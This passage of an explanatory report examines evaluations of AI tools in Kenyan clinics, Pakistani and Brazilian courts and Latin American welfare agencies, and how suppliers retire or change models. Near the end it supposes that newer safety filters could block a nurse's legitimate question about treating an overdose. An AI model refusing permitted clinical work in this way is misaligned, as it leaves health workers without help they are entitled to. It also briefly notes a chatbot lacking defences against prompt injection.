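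Small gaps in the data also matter because there were so few failures. The two groups' failure counts differed by only eight, and the researchers lost contact with 90 patients (about 1%), 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other.

The evidence on safety has similar limits. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Finding no harm from the tool among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 6 per 10,000. At that rate, around 250 patients would be harmed across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. If the reviewers recognised harm correctly, the trial rules out frequent serious harm but not rare harm.

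Clinicians with the tool did write better notes. The Kenyan panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. The panel also rated 1,000 of the tool's red alerts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
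| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |

About 1 red alert in 24 was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases, which suggests that clinicians often had good advice on the screen but did not fully act on it. Because the panel rated only red alerts, these figures do not show how many serious problems the tool missed.

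### Why fewer recorded errors need not mean healthier patients

A better diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. In the trial, 17% of the 132 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in the AI group started treatment, compared with 24% of 153 in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5 to 6% of those at risk in each group.

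Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool flagged the child's raised heart rate, and Njeri listened to the heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. The finding may matter enormously to that child, but it might not show up in a two-week count of treatment failures.

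Whether patients seek care elsewhere after a visit can also be a misleading measure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier to leave with a drug, even one they did not need. A ministry that judged clinics by how few patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

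The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Its organisers offered no incentives to use AI Consult, whereas Penda had coached its staff heavily in the earlier study. About half of Penda's clinicians had used the tool until a few days before the trial, and Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who used it learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of them then joined the group without AI, they would have kept those habits and narrowed the difference between the groups. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than clinicians in an ordinary public clinic.

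Both studies tested GPT-4o, and the trial used its May 2025 release. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026 and published it that summer, about a year after the patients enrolled. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and later models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to reason better. A newer model might well give fewer bad alerts, but it would not by itself get more patients onto blood-pressure treatment.

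The trial provides cost data that a ministry can use. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. Those figures exclude the cost of the records software, the training and the staff who keep the system running.

### An audit that looked at who receives the false alerts

An audit of Robot Laura, an AI system used in Brazilian hospitals, shows that an average can hide large differences between groups of patients. Robot Laura was built locally and is not an imported frontier model. It uses vital signs from the previous 24 hours, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit from Eticas, an auditing organisation, which published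 it in 2021. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) retells its findings.

Auditors compared the predictions of Robot Laura, a system trained to predict death in hospital, with what happened to patients in 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. Its developers had set it to raise too many alerts so that it would miss fewer patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of men, but only 17.4% died. For women, it predicted death for 26.2%, and 12.3% died. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were correct for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women.

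Part of that gap could exist because alerts are less often correct in a group where fewer people die. But the auditors also found that the system disproportionately missed younger women who were at risk, which a lower death rate would not explain. Staff therefore had reason to distrust the system for young women, whether or not it raised an alert.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because dividing 2,874 records by age and sex leaves small groups. The audit also judged alerts by whether patients died, so an alert that led staff to save a patient would count as wrong. It still recommended warning staff that the system underestimates risk in women aged 18 to 39, adjusting the alert threshold, retesting by group and publishing the error rates. Neither Penda study gives a comparable breakdown of how often alerts were correct for different kinds of patient.

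### Whose judgement sets the standard?

Most developers test medical models on question sets long before any clinic uses them. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and a model grades each answer against criteria that doctors wrote. Because the conversations are open-ended, HealthBench is closer to real practice than a multiple-choice exam. Mutisya and colleagues (2025), a Kenyan-led team, object in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that the criteria rest on doctors' opinions rather than graded clinical evidence.

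Doctors' opinions reflect where they trained and what their hospitals can provide, so a model could lose marks for following a Kenyan guideline that the doctors who wrote the criteria did not have in mind. Mutisya and colleagues add that the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases and that the automated grader may also be biased. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to advice backed by stronger evidence.

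Penda's experience supports the concern about guidelines. Even with Kenyan guidance in the tool's instructions, clinicians who answered the 2025 survey asked for a closer match with national guidelines, and one named meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency as problem areas. The proposal also has a weakness, because guidelines go out of date and contain little about patients with several illnesses at once. Someone would still have to use judgement in those cases, but linked criteria would at least let a ministry see which rule a model had broken and replace criteria that do not fit its own policy.

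### Who did the work, and could a ministry repeat it?

No health ministry commissioned or paid for any of the three evaluations of tools in use:

| Evaluation | Permission or access | Funder or commissioner | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda study, 2025 | Health ministry, Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County, science commission, ethics committee | OpenAI | Penda and OpenAI |
| Randomised trial | Two counties, science commission, ethics committee | Gates Foundation | Kenyan and British researchers with Penda; the health nonprofit PATH as sponsor |
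| Robot Laura audit | Developer supplied the records | Inter-American Development Bank | Eticas |

The trial was more independent of the supplier than the 2025 study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and now also funds Horizon 1000. The authors still reported a main result that did not favour the tool, and doctors outside Penda judged the outcomes.

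Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, which left only the approvals for research.

An audit like the one of Robot Laura would be the easiest to repeat. A ministry would need an analyst and a few thousand records of each prediction and the patient's outcome, but no access to the model's inner workings. AI Consult is harder to audit this way because it comments on every kind of illness, so an auditor can't judge it by a single outcome. A panel of local doctors would have to review a sample of notes and alerts, as the Kenyan physicians did.

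Agweyu and colleagues have made part of that work easier. They published the full instructions that Penda gives the model, and they plan to release the notes, alerts and expert ratings from the 2,000 reviewed visits. Penda and its software supplier also offer outsiders a test copy of the system for $700 plus up to $500 a month. An exact replication would still need the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which only OpenAI can provide.

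Few ministries could run a separate trial of 139,000 patients, but Horizon 1000 could include that many. A trial of that size would need 139 patients from each of 1,000 clinics, although one that assigned whole clinics would need more because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. Governments could draw lots to decide which clinics receive the tools first and compare them with those still waiting, but they would have to plan this before the tools arrive. The results would also come from public and rural clinics, where Penda's findings may not hold. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, a large funder of health programmes, warned at Davos that many African primary-care facilities lack internet access and that some lack electricity.

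## What is known about AI in courts and welfare offices?

Courts and welfare offices cannot check their decisions the way a clinic can, by phoning patients two weeks after a visit to ask whether they are better. If a judge misreads a contract or a caseworker rejects a valid claim, the mistake usually surfaces only when someone contests it, and many people lack the money or knowledge to do so. Researchers evaluating AI in courts have therefore relied on things they can count, such as closed cases, appeals and writing scores. In welfare, auditors have mostly examined an older kind of system that scores people for risk.

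### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil and 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on an experiment with JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for the country's trial courts with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges. The experiment enrolled 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

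JudgeGPT relies on two American companies, OpenAI for the GPT-4 family of models and Microsoft for Azure, the cloud service they run on. The researchers added a library of 128,292 Pakistani court rulings and 943 Pakistani statutes. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search picks the ten most relevant passages and the software sends them to the model with the question. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages so the judge can check them. Judges also pasted in whole draft judgments. The researchers had to remove the parties' names before printing examples, which means that litigants' personal details had already gone to the cloud service.

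The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Access and general training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| No access | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

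The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with practical assignments. It taught judges to use JudgeGPT for editing and summarising, and to check every citation against its source. The general course covered subjects such as legal search tools and bias in AI, but not JudgeGPT.

Targeted training led judges to use AI much more. Forty weeks after getting their accounts, judges who had taken the targeted course had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with general training had sent fewer than 50. This matches the fourfold difference that Mehmood and colleagues report. The gap is wider in their totals for the whole experiment, but many of the judges with targeted training had held their accounts for up to 11 months longer.

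The number of judges and other account holders who used JudgeGPT each month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 accounts. Some may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. Before the experiment, about a quarter of the judges knew any large language model, but in the follow-up survey 55% of those without a JudgeGPT account said they often used generative AI.

### Did the courts close more cases?

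In the median district, about 20% of the judges had joined the first targeted course. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district closed 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have otherwise, an increase of 6.3%. JudgeGPT cost about $6 a month per active user to run, not counting the staff who built and maintained it. The researchers calculate that, if their estimate is right, the tool saved about $38 for every dollar spent, based on what it would cost to hire enough judges to do the same work.

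The estimate is weaker than the randomised design suggests. Pakistan publishes case figures only for whole districts, and the latest cover 2024. Both the judges without JudgeGPT and those with only general training joined in February 2025, after the period those figures cover. The estimate therefore compares districts where many judges joined the first course with districts where few did, rather than judges who had the tool with judges who did not. Random assignment decided which group a judge entered, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have been speeding up their casework anyway.

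The researchers checked for this and found that districts with many and few trained judges had looked similar beforehand. That makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, especially because the national figures change so much from year to year. Pakistan's courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis accounts for changes that affected all districts equally, but not for a nationwide push that worked better in some districts than in others.

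The effect also looks very large for how much the judges used JudgeGPT. The paper's figures imply that each trained judge closed about 38 additional cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. Between March and August 2024, when only the first group had accounts, the average account holder had about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT. Each conversation would have had to help close nearly four additional cases. A judge who reused one well-drafted order in many similar cases might manage that, but it seems more likely that something else contributed.

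The model seems to have changed during the year. According to a cost appendix, JudgeGPT began using the GPT-4 family in August 2024, five months after the first judges received their accounts. As with the Nairobi trial, the results may not hold for newer models.

### What appeal rates and writing scores miss

Closing cases faster helps litigants only if the decisions remain as good. Mehmood and colleagues looked first at appeals within the district courts, which average about 19 per 1,000 closed cases. In the median district, the rate fell by about 0.17 per 1,000, or less than 1%. They take this as a sign that faster decisions were not worse, but call the evidence on appeals suggestive. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative but can take years.

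To appeal, a litigant has to recognise that the decision is wrong, know the deadline and pay the costs. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer loses because a summary of the file left out a rent receipt. The tenant may never learn that the judge overlooked it, or that this could be a reason to appeal. The district totals do not separate litigants with lawyers from those without.

How well the appeal rate measures wrong decisions depends on how many wronged litigants appeal. The paper's 95% confidence interval allows for a rise of up to about 0.1 appeals per 1,000 cases in a court where every judge took the targeted course. If one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, that rise would mean at most one additional wrong decision per 1,000 cases, but if only one in a hundred appeals, it could mean ten. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about commercial disputes between companies with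 lawyers, but much less so about poor litigants who represent themselves.

Timing may also explain the small fall. Some appeals filed in 2024 concerned decisions made in 2023. When closures rise quickly, the number of appeals per closed case drops for a while even if litigants behave as before. If one appeal in seven concerned a decision from the previous year, the delay alone would produce a fall of the size the researchers found.

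A court can close more cases while people without lawyers end up worse off. Courts close cases by judgment, but also by dismissing them when a party fails to appear. If JudgeGPT helped a judge write such dismissals faster, the court would close more cases, but the people involved might never have had a hearing.

The second measure of quality was the writing. Judges submitted rulings from before and after the course, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared pairs by the same judge on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. The model was not given the order in which the rulings were written. It rated the later ruling as better in about 59% of pairs from judges with targeted training and 42% from judges without access, a difference that chance could explain. Two Pakistani lawyers also compared 90 pairs. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model's choices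 71% of the time.

But neither the model nor the lawyers had the case file, so they could judge whether a ruling was clear and well argued, but not whether it described the evidence correctly. Language models are very good at producing clear, orderly text, so a score based on the text alone favors them. Raters of the clinicians' notes in Nairobi faced a similar difficulty, but there a separate trial followed the patients. The paper's count of legal arguments has the same limitation, because it records how many statutes and precedents a ruling mentions, not whether they support the conclusion.

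The sample was small, with only 259 judges, and not random, because the judges chose which rulings to hand in as coursework. In a stronger test, experienced judges would reread a random sample of complete files without knowing who had used AI. To detect a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,050 files from each group, as in the earlier comparison of two languages. They would also have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision.

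In nearly 60% of the prompts in the JudgeGPT chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of a law, procedure or concept. In about a fifth, they had already decided and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as deciding who should win or writing the reasoning from bare facts. One judge asked whether an accused person in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. The logs do not show whether judges followed such advice, but a court could use them to choose which files to reread first.

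### A drafting tool at Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court launched its own generative tool, MARIA, in December 2024. According to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024), it can summarise each judge's position in the court's record format. It also drafts headnotes, the short official summaries at the top of rulings that lawyers search and cite. Itabira Online reports that MARIA can also suggest responses to the opening petition in one type of case, the constitutional complaint.

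The court developed MARIA with companies it found through a public call. Rest of World, a news outlet, reported in 2025 that the tool uses Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT models. Burgos (2026) notes in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* that the court has not published the technical details. A lawyer who finds an odd sentence in a headnote therefore cannot tell which company's model produced it, or whether that model has changed since the last ruling.

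In a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, Burgos compared MARIA's headnotes with human-written ones for the same 17 constitutional cases. The rulings all came out before the tool's launch. Burgos generated MARIA's headnotes in a test environment and assessed them before anyone had corrected them, using ten criteria for structure, accuracy and language.

MARIA reproduced the content of the rulings about as faithfully as the human writers did. It invented a fact in one of the 17 cases. Its recurring weaknesses were in communication, though in some cases its headnote was better than the official one. Burgos also found that it wrote different headnotes for two cases in which the judge's opinion was identical. Burgos concludes that the tool is useful for first drafts but that staff should keep checking every one.

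A sample of 17 is too small to establish how often MARIA invents facts, since one error in 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29%. But Burgos compared each summary with the original opinion, which tested whether the two matched. The Pakistani writing scores could not show this. Any court could make the same comparison with its own staff and a few weeks' work, without the supplier's help.

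MARIA is one of many such systems. Burgos reports that Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, has 147 AI systems on its register. Macedo finds that the courts depend heavily on private products such as GPT-4 and Copilot, and calls dependence on foreign technology a critical challenge. Ayres and Caram report in *Brazil hires OpenAI to cut costs of court battles* that the government's lawyers, in the solicitor general's office, also turned to OpenAI's models, supplied by Microsoft, to screen thousands of lawsuits against the state. If the lawyers in a case and the court that hears it use the same model, both could overlook the same argument.

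### Rules for judges who use chatbots

Many judges start using AI before their court provides a tool. Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of judges had used AI for work, but only 9% said that their institution had issued guidelines or offered training. Brazil goes further and makes training mandatory, mainly for judges, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

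Brazil's National Council of Justice set its rules on AI in courts in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*. Judges may use generative AI to help draft decisions, but they must review the result. They should preferably use tools that their court provides and monitors. Itabira Online reports that if the court has none, judges may subscribe to a commercial chatbot themselves, as long as they follow the council's risk criteria.

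The World Bank's *Avoiding Juris-fiction* describes a Colombian judge who used ChatGPT to draft almost 30% of a ruling on a child's fundamental rights. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the ruling in its judgment T-323 of 2024. The court accepted AI as an aid but held that AI must not replace the judge's own reasoning.

Pakistan's Supreme Court took a similar position in April 2025. According to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025), the court approved of AI for legal research, drafting and even decision support, but ruled out using it to replace judges. It recommended that the bodies responsible for judicial policy write detailed guidelines. Justice Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the judgment, had advised on the development of JudgeGPT.

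Nepal's Supreme Court adopted a stricter policy in July 2026. The policy allows AI for legal research, case management and documents that contain no decisions, but bans it from judgments and other texts that need judicial discretion. The chief registrar's reason, quoted by Dulal in *Nepal's courts embrace AI, keep judgment writing human*, is that AI may cite laws that do not exist.

That danger was serious in early models. The World Bank article cites a 2024 study in which language models gave false answers to 58% to 88% of questions about US federal cases, and did worse on less prominent courts. Those models are long out of date. But the risk comes from legal research at least as much as from writing, and research is Nepal's main intended use of AI. By contrast, the targeted course in Pakistan warned judges against asking open legal questions, because the answers are hard to verify, and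 encouraged them to use the tool to improve text they had written themselves.

Nepal's ban protects the judge's independence by keeping anyone else's words out of the judgment. The Pakistani course targets factual errors, which a judge can spot more easily in an edited draft than in an unfamiliar list of precedents. A court that wants both protections would need to restrict the tool's use in judgments and have someone look up every authority the tool cites.

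Nepal's policy also requires an assessment of each system's reliability, transparency and possible bias before the courts use it. The other three sets of rules, as these sources describe them, do not require advance testing as clearly. But according to the policy, Nepal's judiciary still lacks a long-term plan to fix weaknesses in its technology, staffing and institutions, so it is unclear who will carry out the assessments.

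Courts will also struggle to enforce any of these limits when judges use private chatbots. JudgeGPT's operators kept its conversations, which is how researchers know that some Pakistani judges asked it to decide cases. When a judge uses a personal subscription, the supplier and the judge hold the record, and the court may never find out about the use.

### A risk score for 3.9 million children

Welfare agencies have long used software to decide whom to help or investigate first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of one such system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system estimates how much danger each of 3.9 million children is in, using 280 variables from seven sources, including school and criminal records. Every month it gives local childhood offices in pilot areas a list of children to look at first and suggests an alert for those in the top 5%. The government developed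 the system with an academic centre on another continent.

Eticas carried out the audit at the urging of the international institution that had paid for the system. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the work never released it. The two authors published the findings in 2026 without naming the country. They do not know whether the government made any of the recommended changes, and they assume the system is still running.

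The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, although officials presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers tried five possible targets and chose the one that the model predicted best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because places are limited, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. The model flags children who resemble past cases, so it can miss the kinds of children whom the authorities have always missed.

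Its developers reported an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94. This means there is a 94% chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen child who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In practice, an office acts on children who score above a cut-off. At the cut-off for alerts, the model found 73% of the children who were later separated and missed the other 27%. A caseworker who hears "94%" may be too confident that a child without an alert is safe.

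About 3 in 1,000 children have the outcome. At a base rate this low, most alerts will be wrong, as in the earlier example of the village clinic. The table below gives a rough estimate of how many, which is calculated from the audit's figures and is not one of its findings. It assumes that the system applies the 5% cut-off to all 3.9 million children, and that the base rate and the 73% detection rate hold for all of them.

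| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| No alert | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

About 1 alert in 23 would be correct, a positive predictive value of 4.4%. There are fewer alerts in practice because only pilot areas receive the lists, but the proportion would be about the same if those areas resemble the rest of the country.

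Whether 4.4% is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to. A child with an alert is about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child, but for each one who is separated, about 22 others with alerts are not. If the office offers a nursery place or a visit from a nurse, those 22 families may also benefit, and some of their children may be in danger without ever entering the programme. If the alert starts an investigation, the office puts 22 families under suspicion for each case it finds. Either way, reviewing all 195,000 children once, at three hours each, would occupy about 340 caseworkers for a year.

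The errors also fell unevenly. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they probably appear less often in the records, and the system may overlook them. Indigenous children received higher risk predictions than others, although the developers had left Indigenous status out of the data. Other variables, such as income and location, can carry much of the same information. Leaving out Indigenous status also made the difference harder to monitor.

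Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. This may reflect real danger within families, but the pattern can also reinforce itself, because an alert leads to a caseworker visit, the visit creates a new record, and that record raises the scores of siblings. The same process could make the model look more accurate than it is, since the agency partly decides whether children are separated from their families.

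The auditors also found that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model. The system still scored these children every month, even though no test result applied to them.

### How few systems anyone has audited

This audit is one of very few. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or 10 to 15 under their strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, and for most of them there is little public information on whether they are still in use or how well they work.

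The two numbers cannot be read as a ratio, because they cover different regions and the list of 234 is incomplete. The count also comes from an organisation that sells audits and did much of the auditing it counted. Evaluations such as the one of MARIA may fall outside its definitions or have appeared too late to be included. Even if the count missed half of the audits, the total would be small. The organisation found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and it attributes the shortage mainly to a lack of funders who insist on audits.

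Auditors have often depended on someone with the power to grant access to the files. In Buenos Aires, a court provided that access after civil-society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the city was allowed to use only to find fugitives. Technical examinations that the court ordered in 2022 showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

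Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that works out whether records in different government databases belong to the same person. A wrong match in such a system could make a poor family lose its benefits because it appears to own a namesake's car. The Telugu tests showed that names spelled in two scripts are easy to confuse. Nobody compelled the authorities to cooperate, and Amnesty did not get access to the system. It published its method and human rights findings instead.

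Some researchers have studied these systems without access to them. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method to reconstruct a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta, and found contaminated training data. In India, LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections, broken down by caste. The analysis showed which workers were paid late, which may be what a ministry most needs to know, but it did not explain what the software had done in each case.

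### From risk scores to imported language models

Most of the systems in these audits are predictors that governments or local companies built for one task, not imported frontier models, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often GPT or Gemini would make a mistake in a benefits office. An auditor can compare the number a predictor gives each person with what later happened. A language model may write a letter, summarise a file or answer a question, and each task needs its own standard for a correct result. Its output can also change when the same request is repeated, as MARIA's headnotes did.

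Several of the auditors' questions still apply to language models. An office that asks a model to pick out suspicious claims is using it as a predictor, so the arithmetic of rare events is the same as for the children. An auditor should also ask what the office is measuring, because "cases closed" can be as misleading a proxy for justice as "separated from the family" was for danger. Removing a claimant's ethnicity from a prompt does not guarantee equal treatment, because the model can still pick up clues from a name, an address or a way of writing.

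Three Indian studies in the same count are closer to an importing state's situation. They tested commercial face and speech recognition services through an API, and all three found that services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices. The researchers needed only a set of local examples and ordinary access to the service. A welfare ministry could use the same approach to compare a language model's answers to claimants who write in different languages or dialects.

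Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a few language models that deal with the public, taken from 13 short assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ, Germany's development agency, between 2022 and 2026. The examples include a Kenyan chatbot that helps people find government services, a Ugandan chatbot that summarises public audit reports, and a service that advises farmers in Kenya and India. None of the 13 systems decides who receives a benefit. Eticas and GIZ looked for risks in the design, often at an early stage, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report no error rates for the chatbots.

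The assessment of the farming service, for example, found that its developers had checked answers against a prepared set of questions and that people reviewed replies on sensitive topics. But the developers had no systematic defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate the model, and no plan for incidents caused by AI. It was also unclear who would correct wrong advice once it had reached a farmer, because several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service.

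The most harmful mistake in a benefits office might never appear in its records. If a chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she does not qualify for a pension, she may never apply. The office then has no claim, refusal or appeal to count, and its workload may even appear lighter. Staff could look for such errors by testing the chatbot with invented claimants whose entitlement they have already worked out. They could also phone some of the people who used the chatbot and did not apply.

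## What can the supplier change, withhold or withdraw?

A welfare office that tests its chatbot with fictional claimants learns only how the chatbot answered that week. The supplier, a company in another country, decides whether the same model will still be available next year, which filters are applied to it, who may use it and what it costs.

### New models behind old names

A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one fixed version. Developers also offer undated names, which they can reassign to newer versions. Google moved the name gemini-flash-latest to a new model in January 2026 and to another in May. An office that used this name would have had three different models in about four months without changing its own software.

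A dated model name prevents such surprises only until the developer retires that version. The table compares the minimum notice developers offer with the notice they gave in recent cases. It draws on OpenAI's list of retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Developer | Minimum notice | Recent retirement | Notice given | What happens to later requests |
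|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for standard models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o, January 2027 | 92 days | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2026 | 61 days | They fail |
| Google | None in its release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 2026 | 29 days | They go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Google | None in its release notes | Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 14 days | They go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

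Some of these models were available for only about two months. Google released Gemini 4 Argon for general use on 13 October 2026 and will redirect its users on 15 December. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available for eight weeks, and Google announced its end in the release notes on the day the redirection began. In September Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models would stay available until further notice, but 45 days later it announced that it would withdraw two of them.

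Redirecting requests to another model keeps a service running, but the ministry may not have tested that model. A failed request is more disruptive but easier to notice. Staff can catch a redirection if their software records which model produced each answer. They also need to know which retirement dates apply to them, because Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules, not Anthropic's.

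Developers also change which settings users can adjust. The Nairobi trial ran GPT-4o at a "temperature" of 0.1, a low setting that makes answers vary less between runs. Anthropic's newest API version rejects this setting, and Google deprecated it in July 2026. To find out how consistent a newer model is, a tester has to ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary.

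Safety filters can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 came with more guardrails than GPT-4o, including some to detect possible health concerns. These may protect a distressed user, but in a clinic, where every request involves a health concern, they could block a nurse's question about treating an overdose. The report was about ChatGPT, and the API may behave differently, so a ministry's test set should include legitimate requests that look alarming.

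Users often have to spot such changes themselves. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains a complaint that non-English voice services got worse between an undated model and a dated version. OpenAI has not confirmed this there, but the earlier results in Telugu and Kiswahili suggest developers could easily miss a decline that appears only in some languages.

### The Nairobi trial and the end of GPT-4o

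The trial of AI Consult is the best evidence available on a language model in African primary care, and it took longer to reach readers than its model has left to run:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | The trial enrols its first patients |
| 16 July 2025 | Enrolment ends |
| 16 December 2025 | *Nature Medicine* receives the paper |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keeps it in the API |
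| 26 June 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave the API |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o stops accepting standard API requests |

A ministry that read the paper on the day it came out had less than seven months to use the model the paper described. OpenAI gave about half the notice required by its own six-month minimum, which it can shorten for safety or compliance reasons. Its list of retirements gives no reason in this case. Enrolling the trial's patients took 85 days and following up the last of them took another 14, so even a team that started on the day of the notice could not have repeated the trial before the shutdown.

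It isn't clear which version of GPT-4o the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues call it the May 2025 release but enrolled their first patients in April. OpenAI's shutdown notice lists only versions from August and November 2024. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong, and a ministry cannot tell which from the paper.

Some of the findings will still apply after GPT-4o is replaced. Clinicians often failed to act on good advice, and few patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Those problems lie mostly in the clinics, so they would probably persist with a newer model. The panel's ratings of the red alerts depend much more on the model.

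Penda can easily switch AI Consult to another model, but it adjusted the tool's instructions to suit GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues report that early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories until Penda loosened the threshold. A new model might respond differently to the same instructions and bring the unwanted alerts back. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is of little use.

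A smaller test fits into a short notice period. Before the 2025 study, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. That result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of up to about 3%, but a team could repeat the review within two weeks for every new model. A test large enough to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, like the language comparison described earlier, would take one person more than four weeks to mark for the new model alone. That would use up the 29 days' notice Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

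The ministry also needs the old model's answers for comparison. It has to collect them before the shutdown and should keep them on its own machines. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its tool for running and storing evaluations at the end of November. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them, and it has committed to preserving its models' weights. It hopes to make old models available again but has set no date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, at a negotiated price.

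### What can cut off supply

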